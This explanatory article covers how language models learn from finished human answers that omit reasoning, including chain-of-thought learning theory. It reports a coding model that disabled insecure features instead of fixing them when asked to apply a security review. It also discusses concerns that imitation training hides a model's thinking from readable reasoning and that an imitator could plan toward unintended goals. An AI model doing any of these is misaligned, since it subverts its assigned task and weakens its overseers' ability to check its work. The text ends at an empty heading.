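# Missing reasoning in human-written answers and what models learn from imitating them

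## What does written human work leave out, and how do models learn from it?

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting text that people have written. Most of what it learns from is finished work, such as answers, proofs, court opinions and essays. The writers did calculations, tried ideas that failed and changed their minds, then published the result and discarded most of the rest. Researchers therefore study what a model can learn from a *finished answer*, meaning the published text without the work that led to it, and whether the model can supply the missing work itself.

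A small arithmetic puzzle has the whole problem in it. Use the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, once each, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, to make 24. The rules in Plus' *3 3 8 8 Puzzle* (2001) (Plus is an online mathematics magazine from Cambridge) allow fractions along the way, but no powers, no square roots and no gluing an 8 to a 3 to make 83. The page gives a near miss, 3 × 8 + 3/8, which comes to 24 and three-eighths. The answer is

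8 / (3 − 8/3) = 24.

Anyone can check in a few seconds that 8 ÷ (3 − 8/3) = 24, since 3 − 8/3 is 1/3 and 8 divided by 1/3 is 24. Finding that expression from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 is harder. The numbers have six distinct orders, and there are 64 ways to choose three operations and five ways to place the brackets, so a solver working blindly has 1,920 expressions to try, though many are equal in value. According to *3388*, a page on the school mathematics site NRICH, a pupil named Alex did more or less that, using a spreadsheet to go through the combinations until one worked. The page gives the answer and a sentence about the spreadsheet but leaves out the failed attempts.

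### What goes missing

Written mathematics can leave out most of the work behind it. In Computational Complexity's *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a researcher recalls spending weeks on a theorem and writing up only the last day's work. Sometimes even the final argument is missing. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) reproduces an algebra lemma whose entire proof is "This is immediate from the definitions." The proof leaves the reader to recall that "algebraic over a field" means being a root of some nonzero polynomial with coefficients in that field, and to notice that those coefficients also belong to any larger field containing it.

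Full records of a mathematical search are rare, but *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) has one, because an AI system did the searching and kept logs while mathematicians steered it. The Grothendieck constant measures how far a tractable approximation to certain hard optimization problems can overshoot the true optimum. The resulting theorem, that the constant is at least 6π/11 (about 1.7136), fits on one line, but the project took roughly 240 sessions and 2,091 calls to the main reasoning model. For a while the system was working on the opposite problem, an *upper* bound. It tried six different routes, which all failed against the same obstruction, and began a seventh. The mathematicians then told it to stop and try to prove that the obstruction was unavoidable, which eventually gave the lower bound. A proof in the usual style would open with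 the inequality and leave out how these failures led to it.

*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure in mathematical work. A failed strategy is an attempted proof or construction that neither reaches its goal nor refutes it. A developmental dead end is a concept or research direction that yields little within some span of time, and it takes much longer to discover. *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (2024) argues for "motivated proofs", in which the author explains where each step came from. According to the paper, turning an ordinary proof into a motivated one takes reasoning and a deeper understanding of the proof, so a reader can't simply fill in the missing part.

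Judges leave out as much of their reasoning, partly on purpose. In his lecture *Sausages and the Judicial Process*, Neuberger (2014), then president of the UK Supreme Court, described two ways of reasoning that judges combine. They work through the facts and the law to an answer, and they also pick the answer that seems right and check whether the law allows it. He singled out one Law Lord as unusual for being open about reasoning backward from an answer. He also thought it healthy for a judge to change his mind now and then, even after writing a first draft, though he did not want judges to deliberate in public. US Supreme Court justices confer in a room that nobody else may enter. *Behind the Velvet Curtain* (Black and Johnson, 2018) cites a count showing that at least one justice changed position in 36.6% of cases under Chief Justice Burger (1969 to 1986). In Massachusetts, the law even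 protects the omission. When prosecutors there tried to make a judge hand over his notes, the state's highest court refused and called the privilege absolute (WBUR, 2012).

An edited essay leaves out more ordinary things, mostly deletions and pauses. Tian, Crossley and Van Waes (2025), in *The KLiCKe Corpus*, logged every keystroke and mouse action of 4,992 adults who each had half an hour to write an argumentative essay. The median writer made about 3,000 keystrokes. Unlike the essay alone, the log can be used to rebuild every earlier version of the text. Tian and colleagues point out that large public collections of this kind are rare. Even theirs can show only that a writer stopped for ten seconds, not what the writer was thinking.

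These cases mix four kinds of missing work: calculation, search, background knowledge and deliberation over wording. A reader can recover some of these much more easily than others. Calculation is easy to recover because the answer determines the steps. A reader of the Plus page, for example, posted the steps from 8/(3 − 8/3) through 8/(1/3) to 24. Search is harder to recover because the same answer could have come after one failed attempt or 1,919. Background knowledge is usually available in another text, but the reader has to know which one. Deliberation over wording leaves almost no trace unless someone recorded the writer's keystrokes.

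### Learning by predicting the next token

A model reads and produces text as *tokens*, units that are each a word or part of one. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, developers run it over a huge body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity they push down is the loss. For a text of L tokens Ishibashi and colleagues write it as

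−Σ log p(x_t | x_<t), summed over t = 1, …, L,

and average it over the training texts. Here x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is everything before it. The model always predicts from the human's own earlier tokens, never from its own guesses.

After pretraining, developers often train the model further on pairs of a question x and a human-written answer y, computing the loss only on the answer's tokens. This is *supervised fine-tuning*, and the loss on a single pair is −log p(y | x). Both stages are *imitation training*, because they raise the probability the model gives to human text.

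Suppose a model splits the answer 8/(3 − 8/3) into nine tokens, one per character. In this invented example, it gives the opening 8 a probability of 0.5, the opening bracket 0.2, the minus sign 0.9, and the other six tokens 1 each. The probability of the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the loss is −ln 0.09, about 2.41. If training raises the bracket's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the probability of the answer rises to 0.27 and the loss falls to 1.31.

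The bracket is arguably the step that solves the puzzle, because it commits the writer to dividing by a difference, but it is only one of nine tokens in the loss. The loss also has no term for whether the expression equals 24. Readers of Plus posted wrong solutions under the puzzle too (one cubes a 3, another uses 3 three times), and training on that page pushes a model toward those in the same way.

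### The reasoning as an unrecorded variable

Write z for the reasoning that led to an answer and that nobody wrote down. Statisticians call this a *latent variable*: something that influenced the data without being in it. Adding up over every line of reasoning that might have come before the answer gives

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z).

The chance that a solver gives the answer y is a sum over all the ways the solver might reason. Each term is the chance of reasoning in a particular way, multiplied by the chance that this reasoning ends in y. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) maximizes this sum.

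Suppose one in ten people solving a puzzle thinks of dividing by a fraction, and nine in ten of those get the answer. Everyone else sticks to whole numbers and fails. The probability of the answer y given the puzzle x is then p(y | x) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.09. It would also be 0.09 if 9% of people had memorized the answer and the rest had no idea. Training on only x and y determines this total but not the terms of the sum, so this one puzzle gives a model no information about which group it is imitating. Bare answers to many puzzles can still carry information about method, because people who memorized answers fail on new puzzles.

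Ordinary text usually shows more of the reasoning behind it than a puzzle answer does, but it still leaves some out. A proof, for example, contains steps, but not all the steps its author took or the order in which they came. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat web text in general as a compressed end product of human thought and build a training method on that idea. Li and colleagues suspect that the mix of what people publish and what they omit has shaped what models are good at. Their system was strong at proving a lemma once someone had chosen it, but much weaker at noticing when to change direction. Published papers contain many proofs of lemmas and hardly any accounts of when to change direction. Li and colleagues also name a second possible cause, that a program can score a proof far more easily than a research decision, and one case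 study can't separate the two.

### Writing the steps down

A model can also produce its own z. A *rationale* is written reasoning placed before an answer, whoever wrote it, and a *chain of thought* is the rationale a model writes before its own answer. The reason a chain of thought should help is clearest in the simple formal version used in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026). A function f takes a string x and returns one token, which is appended to x. The longer string is then fed back into f, and this repeats until f has produced T tokens. These T tokens are the chain of thought, and the last of them is the answer.

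Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for every later step, so the text works as memory. A model that has written "3 − 8/3 = 1/3" can read the 1/3 back and divide 8 by it, whereas a model that must answer at once has to do all of this before it writes its first token. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) gives the general condition that a latent z is useful when the step from question to reasoning and the step from reasoning to answer are both easier to model than the direct jump. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025), the probability of an answer after thinking, which is the sum over z above, can differ from the probability the same model gives that answer without thinking.

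*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) prints a chain of thought for another puzzle of this type, with the numbers 2, 8, 12 and 13. The model tries 2 × 13 − 12 − 8, gets 6 instead of 24, and continues. It tries one product twice with the brackets moved and gets 39 both times. It writes "Yes!" for an expression that equals 24.5, then checks it and retracts the claim. Eventually it reaches 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). This chain of thought would not work as a published solution, but it includes the dead ends that Alex's published answer leaves out.

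Hanneke and colleagues also distinguish between training data that pairs each question with the whole chain and data that pairs it with only the final token. The second kind is *answer-only supervision*, which learning theorists call end-to-end supervision.

### Three things imitation might teach

Suppose a model trained on bare answers produces 8/(3 − 8/3) with no steps before it. It may have done some search or arithmetic internally before producing the first token. It may instead have used a shortcut that matches the answers it saw, such as remembering this exact puzzle or fitting the numbers into a template, a/(b − c/d). Or it may have learned only that solutions look like four numbers with a fraction, and guessed correctly by luck. In that case, its next guess might be a wrong answer that looks similar, such as 3 × 8 + 3/8.

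New numbers help to distinguish a model that can solve these puzzles from one that has learned only the template a/(b − c/d), but some new puzzles fit the template too. Another reader of Plus asked how to make 21 from 1, 5, 6 and 7. The answer is 6/(1 − 5/7), so a model that knew only the template could get it right. It would fail to make 24 from 2, 8, 12 and 13, because no arrangement of those numbers in the template works.

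The loss is even less helpful for telling these strategies apart, because it falls whether a model computes the answer, uses a shortcut or guesses in the right style. Style alone lowers the loss because a model that has learned to produce brackets and fractions gives the human answer a higher probability than one that produces prose. A model could also combine the strategies by working out small sums, recalling famous puzzles and guessing in the right style on the rest.

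## Does predicting a finished answer require the reasoning behind it?

A model can lower its prediction loss through shortcuts and guesses that match the text's style, but actual reasoning may lower it further. Some AI researchers conclude that a model that predicts human text well enough must do the reasoning that people left out. Others think that training on finished text mostly fails to teach that reasoning. Both groups have argued mostly through thought experiments in blog posts and comment threads.

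### Predicting can be harder than writing

A well-known argument about language models starts with a list that probably exists somewhere on the internet. Each line gives the product of two primes, then the two primes. The writer of the line "359039, 569, 631" picked two primes and multiplied them. A model predicting the line reads 359039 first and has to factor it to give 569 a high probability. If it tried 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, it would succeed on the 104th prime. With primes a thousand digits long, multiplying is still easy, but no existing computer could factor the product.

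Training rewards a model for putting probability on the token that came next, and some text comes from a process that is much easier to run than to infer from its result. Reaching the lowest possible loss on such text takes more ability than the writer had. The training objective therefore keeps rewarding improvement past the writer's level, which undercuts the common claim that a model trained on human text can't get smarter than the people who wrote it.

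Much of the difficulty comes from the order of the text. If the factors came first, as in "569, 631, 359039", the model would only have to multiply. Published writing often puts the result before the work or leaves the work out. Mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make. A pupil can write 7 × 8 = 54 without understanding his own weaknesses, but a model will predict the 54 better if it has learned which products pupils get wrong and how.

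All of this describes the best possible predictor, and training may stop well short of it. Suppose each number in the list is one token, and a model has learned only that a three-digit prime comes next. There are 143 three-digit primes, so if the model spreads its probability evenly, its loss on that token is ln 143, about 4.96. If it also learns that the smaller prime always comes first, the loss drops to ln 37, about 3.61, because the larger prime has at most three digits and the smaller must therefore be one of the 37 primes between 361 and 599. Factoring would bring the loss to zero, but the model has removed more than a quarter of it without factoring. Whether the model goes further depends on whether small adjustments to its parameters lead toward a factoring method, and on whether using those parameters for something else would reduce the loss more. It probably would, because lists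 of factored numbers are a tiny part of the internet.

One critic compared the situation to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player who ignores the message and picks at random still wins a third of the time, so moderate success at a task is weak evidence of the abilities that perfect performance would require.

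The same critic asked whether a model does its best thinking *in order to* predict what people write, or *by* predicting what people write. Suppose a model forecasts how a news story will turn out, then forecasts it again by continuing a text in which a person reasons step by step about the story. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people wrote down. The critic expected this kind of copying to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically relevant tasks, at least until models became far better predictors. But a model can only copy steps that appear somewhere in its training text.

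### The answer sheet

The answer sheet for a multiple-choice mathematics test might read "1. C, 2. A, 3. D". A student may have worked for an hour to produce those letters, but the sheet shows none of that work. A model that reads the questions and then predicts the letters gets a lower loss if it can solve the problems, and it has to solve each one before predicting that answer. Training on answer sheets therefore rewards a model for solving internally, and at once, problems that people work through slowly and deliberately.

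This argument arose as an objection to the reassuring view that language models would do their hard thinking in a chain of thought that people could read. If answer sheets and similar text teach models to do the work internally, imitation training hides some of that thinking.

How much of the missing reasoning a model can do internally depends on the computation available for each token. A model produces each token in a *forward pass*, a single run through a fixed number of layers, each working on the output of the layers before it. If every known method for a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model can't solve it in one pass, even if doing so would greatly reduce the loss. The defender of the reassuring view guessed that a forward pass has about as many consecutive steps as a human snap judgment. This guess, which only measurement can settle, led the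 defender to expect models without a chain of thought to stay bad at things people can't do by intuition.

A model can also predict some test answers without reasoning. If the longest option is correct more often than chance, the model can learn to favor it, and if the test is popular, it can memorize the answer key. Reasoning improves the model's predictions, but these shortcuts can provide part of the same improvement, and the model is likely to learn them first.

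### Recovering the planner

Krueger (2019) makes a related argument about decisions in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* People reach many of their decisions by planning, so if a flexible model with some preference for simple explanations learns to copy those decisions well, it should contain a good approximation of that planning. But the approximation won't be exact, and Krueger worries that the model might plan toward something its developers never intended, which could be dangerous if it plans well.

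In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, and the AI imitating them plans without that limit. Suppose a shopkeeper orders stock with only the next month in mind. A model that plans further ahead could place the same orders throughout the training records, provided nothing in them depended on what happened after that month. The difference would show only when a shortage was due in six months and the model started buying all the stock it could.

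The weak point is the step from copying decisions to copying the process behind them. Planning is a compact explanation of many varied decisions, but a few habits, such as reordering when the shelf is half empty, explain a narrow set just as well. The records show what the shopkeeper ordered but not how the shopkeeper chose it, as with the 24 puzzle. Krueger also points out that the person may have had information the model lacks, in which case the model's solution could look very different. This is usually the case with published text. He adds that small errors in the copy might be harmless, and that developers could deliberately choose models unable to plan. He was quite unsure how much the problem mattered.

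### Finished books and working code

Newman (2023), in *Process vs. Product*, considered the same training data and expected nearly the opposite. His premises are that language models learn mostly from finished products, and that complex work depends on a process those products don't show. Models are trained on books and working code, but not on the editing and debugging that produced them. An author halfway through a textbook chapter may notice that it depends on an idea planned for later, and go back to change the outline. The training data gives a model that adds the next word few examples of such revisions.

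Newman accepts that some things are easy to learn from finished text, such as the capital of France or the structure of an English sentence. Long multiplication is his example of something that isn't easy to learn this way. Schools teach children a procedure for it rather than showing them lines like 3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679 and waiting for them to spot the pattern. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got that product wrong in all ten of his attempts. He concedes that the test is a bit unfair, because the model's tokens don't line up with digits.

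*Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the blog 4 gravitons, extends the argument to originality in science. The blogger sees no part of having ideas that a machine couldn't do. But scientists leave the indirect route to their ideas out of their papers, so a machine trained on those papers won't necessarily know how to have ideas.

Training data includes some examples of how people work through problems, so the premise about the data is too strong if it means that models never see a process. The web has plenty of lessons on long multiplication, and forums where programmers debug code together over many messages. These examples are a small share of the text and tidier than real work, but they mean a model doesn't have to invent every method from bare results. Newman himself describes a Google tool that learned from the sequence of edits programmers made. Starting from a blank file, it built a working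 skeleton and then added features one at a time, much as a developer would. The edits still didn't show what programmers were thinking when they paused for several minutes.

So the factoring argument and Newman's are compatible. A model would predict finished work better if it could reproduce the missing process, but it may still fail to learn that process from finished work. The two arguments differ on how much of that process a model learns from ordinary training, and neither is enough to settle the question.

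### Which of Newman's expectations failed

Newman named three developments that could prove him wrong. Researchers might find a way for models to learn from as little data as people do. Models might become able to work through a long problem in words, one step at a time. Or a future model might be trained on so many finished products that it could write a whole textbook by matching patterns. He didn't expect any of these to produce human-level general intelligence within a few years. He was fairly skeptical of the step-by-step route and thought it would still need training specific to each task.

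Models soon learned to talk themselves through problems. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's explanation that o1 learned to correct its mistakes and to change approach when one wasn't working. Newman had said models lacked these skills. o1 learned them through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Newman's diagnosis held up much better than his forecast. When he returned to the subject, he noted that o1 and Google's theorem prover AlphaProof both relied on training data showing the path to a solution, and that neither got its new abilities from greater scale.

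Imitation also contributes to a model's ability to reason. According to the programmer antirez, DeepSeek's model R1-Zero learned to reason by generating chains of thought and improving them against a reward, without supervised fine-tuning. He also cites a result in which as few as 1,000 examples were enough to bring out such reasoning in a model. A thousand examples can't teach much mathematics, so the model must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. This is evidence against the strong version of Newman's argument, but it doesn't show that bare answers were enough, since pretraining text also contains worked solutions and arguments.

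Newman also expected that training for complex work would be expensive and that developers might have to repeat it for each skill, and he was partly right. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts for example answers and written-out reasoning. Models then learn by imitating both the answers and the reasoning.

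Newman's doubts about long tasks have held up least well in programming. Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in February as saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) makes a similar claim for very large jobs whose results are easy to check. Newman asked in 2023 how anyone would grade a machine's code or its novels. Code turned out to be easier to grade because a program can run it.

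The agents still fail in ways that wouldn't be visible in a finished product. In October, Willison (2026) described a team that let Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 build much of a game with little supervision. When the team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, the model disabled the insecure features instead of fixing them.

### Copying a skill and copying how it improves

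*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that imitation can copy what someone can do at a given moment, but not how that person improves over months or years. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current models lack this ability. For example, a model won't remember in one conversation what a user explained in the last.

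Byrnes imagines a deep Q network, a program that learns video games by trial and error, playing the Atari game Breakout. It plays badly at first and improves over a million rounds. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns to predict its moves. The transformer's parameters are then frozen, and it plays on alone. Byrnes says it would not keep improving over the next ten million moves until it played far better than the Q network ever had. To do that, it would have to reproduce the effect of the millions of parameter changes that improved the Q network, without changing any of its own parameters.

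An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, find the teacher's learning algorithm among them and run it. A real transformer can only reach the closest approximation that a transformer can compute. The objection to the factoring argument therefore also applies to learning, since the best prediction would require a process that the network can only approximate.

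Byrnes thinks language models can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, and can also imitate Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But he thinks they can't imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to keep imitating Joe as he spends years building a new field. Even if he is right, models could still predict many finished answers. Solving the 24 puzzle, for example, takes search and arithmetic, but not years of learning new concepts. Byrnes's argument matters most for answers that did take years, such as a new theory.

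Byrnes also rejects Newman's remedy of recording the process. Suppose developers trained a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then gave it linear algebra textbooks to read. Nobody has run this experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to build on the textbooks, and that adding the working notes of Arthur Cayley, who helped invent the matrix, wouldn't help. A student changes as she reads, so by the third week the early chapters make sense to her, but the model's parameters stay the same and it has to interpret the whole unfamiliar text in each forward pass.

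The best reply in the comments on the post is that a model can write notes to itself. It can work something out in its later layers and write down the conclusion, which its early layers can use on the next pass. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write notes that suit it. Byrnes answers that such notes only add more textbook material. He seems to dismiss the idea too quickly, because a note written for one particular reader, after many failed explanations, may work where a general textbook doesn't. It is much less clear whether such notes could work for a subject as interconnected as linear algebra.

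Another commenter objected that Byrnes blames imitation for a limit of the transformer. A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only about that many successive learning steps in one pass, whether trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. This seems right, and Byrnes has said that his argument extends beyond imitation. A network with a suitable memory might escape the limit in principle, though Byrnes doubts that training would produce such a solution at a useful scale.

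A commenter gave a small example of a network learning how its teacher learns. They trained a network with a running memory to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training games lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning successfully up to the 100th step. Byrnes finds the larger published attempts unconvincing because they don't separate learning a teacher's tricks from learning how the teacher learns. He proposes stopping the recordings while the teacher is still mediocre, then checking whether the student overtakes it. One commenter thought a published graph already showed this, but withdrew the claim after Byrnes pointed out that the student had probably seen much more of the teacher's progress than the graph displayed.

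## How much harder is a method to learn from answers alone?

Learning theorists have settled, with proofs, a simplified version of the question on which Newman and the factoring argument differ. They compare how many examples and how much computing time a learner needs when it sees only final answers and when it also sees the steps.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) set up the framework that Hanneke and colleagues adopted. In this framework, a rule f produces a chain of T tokens ending in the answer. The learner knows which class of rules f belongs to, but not which rule it is. It trains on either whole chains or answers alone, and is then tested only on its final answers to new questions.

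The same f acts at every step, just as a language model uses the same parameters for every token, so there is only one rule to learn however long the chain is. In an earlier framework, each step had its own rule, and the number of examples needed grew in proportion to T even when the learner saw every step.

### Counting examples

The *sample complexity* of a class of rules is the number of examples a learner needs to get an error rate of at most ε on new questions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of examples. This guarantee must hold for every rule in the class and every distribution of questions.

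If the class contains a finite number of rules, N, then Joshi and colleagues show that

(2/ε) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough, with or without the chain. The learner can pick any rule that matches all the answers it has seen, because a rule with a high error rate is unlikely to match them all by luck. With a million rules, and with ε and δ both at 5%, the formula gives about 670 examples. T doesn't appear in it. In principle, 670 answers are enough whether each one took three steps of reasoning or three million.

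Many classes are infinite, though, so theorists need another way to measure how varied a class is. They usually use the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of yes/no questions for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of answers. For example, the rules "yes if the number is at least c", with any value of c, form an infinite class with a VC dimension of 1. Some of these rules give yes for 5 and others give no, but none gives yes for a number and no for a larger one. For ordinary yes/no learning, the sample complexity is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension.

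Joshi and colleagues proved that, for a class with VC dimension d, the number of examples a learner needs grows at most in proportion to d log T when it is given the chain, and at most in proportion to dT when it is given only answers. A chain of T tokens contains T separate examples of the rule, since each token shows what f does with the string before it. Without the chain, the learner has to allow for every string of 0s and 1s that might have come between the question and the answer. There are about 2^T such strings, and the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is proportional to T.

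Hanneke and colleagues give a small class that shows how answers can be this uninformative. Each rule in it has a secret infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. If the string it reads matches the start of the sequence, the rule produces the next bit of the sequence, and otherwise it produces 0. This class has a VC dimension of 1. Now let T be 3, and suppose the secret sequence starts with 000 and continues with three unknown bits a, b and c:

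- From the question 0, the rule produces 0, 0, a, so the answer is a.
- From the question 00, it produces 0, a, b, so the answer is b.
- From the question 000, it produces a, b, c, so the answer is c.

Each answer gives the learner one of the three bits and no information about the other two. The VC dimension of the final answers is therefore 3, and in general it is T. But a learner that sees the chain for 000 gets all three bits from that one example.

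Hanneke and colleagues showed that the number of answers needed can grow with the number of steps, T, at almost any rate between constant and linear. They built classes with these rates by restricting where the secret sequences can have 1s. For a chain of 10,000 steps, learning could take about as many examples as for one step, 100 times as many if the rate is the square root of T, or 10,000 times as many if it is linear. They also proved that no single number like the VC dimension can both identify the classes with slower-than-linear growth and give a useful limit on that growth. There is no general figure for how much harder it is to learn from answers alone, because it depends on the class.

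Hanneke and colleagues showed that when the learner sees the chain, the number of chains needed doesn't depend on T for any class with a finite VC dimension. However, their bound included an extra factor that can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) removed that factor for chains of 0s and 1s. The number of chains needed is then proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, the same as for learning to predict a single token, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

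Bagging is an old technique in which a learner draws several random samples from its training data, fits a rule to each one, and takes a majority vote of the rules, here on every token. A single fitted rule has T chances to go wrong, and for some classes this makes a factor of log T unavoidable. The vote is right whenever most of the rules are right at that step, even if different rules fail at different steps. With a δ of 5%, the method needs 16 rules for a chain of 1,000 steps and 26 for a million steps. A learner can then train a single rule to copy the chains that the vote produces on new questions, without more human-written chains. An earlier method had already matched the best possible number of examples, but it had to build an enormous graph for every new question.

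### How much a chain gives away

These bounds depend on how varied the class is, but not on how informative its chains are. Some chains are nearly useless. If every chain consisted of the same token repeated, a learner would get nothing from it beyond the answer. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, defined a measure of what a chain adds (CoT stands for chain of thought). Consider every rule h in the class that gives the wrong answer to more than a fraction ε of questions. The CoT information is

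I(ε) = the smallest value, over all such h, of −ln P(h gives the same chain and the same answer as the true rule).

I(ε) is large if every rule with an error rate above ε usually produces a chain of reasoning visibly different from the correct one. For a finite class of N rules, (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε) chains are enough to learn a rule with an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With answers alone, the corresponding formula has ε in place of I(ε).

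Suppose a wrong rule gives the wrong answer to 1% of questions but produces a chain that differs from the correct one on half of them. A learner that checks the rule against answers alone needs 459 examples before the rule has less than a 1% chance of passing every check, while a learner that also has the chains needs seven. For this rule, the logarithm in the definition is about 0.69 with the chain and about 0.01 without it.

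I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so as long as the true rule is in the class, chains can't increase the number of examples needed. At the other extreme, if a chain spells out the rule itself, I(ε) is infinite and one example is enough.

Altabaa and colleagues computed the measure for two toy classes and ran simulated learners to check it. One class was finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a few states, and accept or reject the string at the end. The chain was the list of states visited. For strings of ten symbols, the measure predicted that one chain would be worth about 600 bare answers, and the simulated learners needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer examples with chains than without. Most of the benefit came from the early part of the list.

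The other class was *linear thresholds*, which multiply each of the last few bits by a weight, add up the results, and produce a 1 if the total is high enough. With eight weights and chains of 16 steps, the measure predicted a sixfold saving and the learners achieved about fivefold. So the saving from chains can be a hundred times larger for one kind of method than for another, even when both are very simple.

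### Enough information, but too much work

A learner may have enough examples to determine the rule and still have no practical way to find it. Joshi and colleagues think saving computing time is perhaps the biggest advantage of training on chains, and their results on linear thresholds support this.

There are only finitely many different linear thresholds on d bits, so about d² answers are enough to learn one, however long the chain. It isn't known whether training on answers alone really requires many more examples than training on the chain. The difference in computing time is much clearer. With the chain, every token gives an inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming quickly finds weights that satisfy them all. With answers alone, the learner doesn't know the bits in between, so it can't write those inequalities down. Joshi and colleagues proved that no algorithm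 can learn this class from answers alone in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof assumes that certain circuits are hard to learn, which would follow, for example, from RSA encryption being hard to break.

They also consider Turing machines, a much richer class that can in principle carry out any computation. A Turing machine moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols, and a table determines what it does next. With five internal states and three possible symbols, the table has 15 entries, and there are about 1.4 × 10²² possible tables. By the formula for finite classes, about 2,200 answers would be enough to find a table with an error rate below 5%. But a learner that tried the tables one by one might have to go through 10²² of them. A learner that sees the chain can copy each step into the table, because each step shows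 what the machine did in one situation.

The answer-only setting in this framework is also generous because it lets a learner run each candidate rule for all T steps before comparing answers, whereas a language model that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers for the computation.

### Odd or even

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies a *parity* problem, in which the effect of the missing steps is easy to follow. The question is a string of d bits. Half of the positions count, and the answer is whether they contain an odd or an even number of 1s. The learner has to discover which positions count.

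Take the eight bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1, and suppose positions 1, 3, 6 and 7 count. They hold 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is odd. A learner with answer-only supervision sees the eight bits and the word "odd". Wies and colleagues insert two intermediate labels before the answer, by splitting the four positions into pairs:

- Positions 1 and 3 hold 1 and 1, so the first label is even.
- Positions 6 and 7 hold 1 and 0, so the second label is odd.
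- An even number plus an odd number is odd, which gives the answer.

Each label now depends on only two earlier items.

Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. At each update, the training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss (these numbers together are the gradient) and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. This works well when a nearly correct rule does better than a bad one. In the parity puzzle, getting only some of the positions right doesn't lower the loss. A guess with three of the four positions right agrees with the true answer on exactly half of all possible strings, as does a guess with none right.

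*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) bounds how much the gradient can depend on the true rule. If that rule is drawn at random from a set of |H| rules, any two of which agree exactly half the time, then at any setting of the parameters the gradient's variance across the possible rules is at most G²/|H|, where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. With 8 bits, there are only 70 ways to choose the four positions that count. With 32 bits, there are about 601 million ways to choose 16, so the gradient is almost the same whichever positions count. The bound holds for any network, so making the network larger doesn't solve the problem. With intermediate labels, the first label depends on a single pair of positions, and 32 bits contain only 496 pairs.

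Wies and colleagues proved that with these labels, a simple recurrent network (one that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running memory) can learn the puzzle in a number of updates that grows polynomially with d. Without the labels, the number grows exponentially. The network sees the correct earlier labels during training but must use its own afterwards, so mistakes can build up, though the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates at the individual steps.

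They also tried the puzzle on a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model of the time. With 32 bits and no intermediate labels, it had learned nothing after more than two million updates, but with the labels it learned the task easily.

The parity result shows a limit of gradient descent, not a lack of information in the answers. Each answer gives an equation about which positions count, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For eight bits, ten random examples usually give enough equations to find the positions by elimination, as in school algebra. The proof of failure also covers only gradient descent that uses the full average over the data. Wies and colleagues note that versions using random samples can learn parities from a specially constructed starting point, though nobody trains language models that way.

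Their more general theorem has no such exception. Any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time breaks down into simple logical operations, and a network can learn the function efficiently if the training data includes the result of every operation. For some of these functions, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from the answers alone and do noticeably better than guessing. Labeling every operation takes many labels, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a handful would give a similar advantage. They also say it is still unclear which tasks need such labels.

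### Two easy problems that became one hard one

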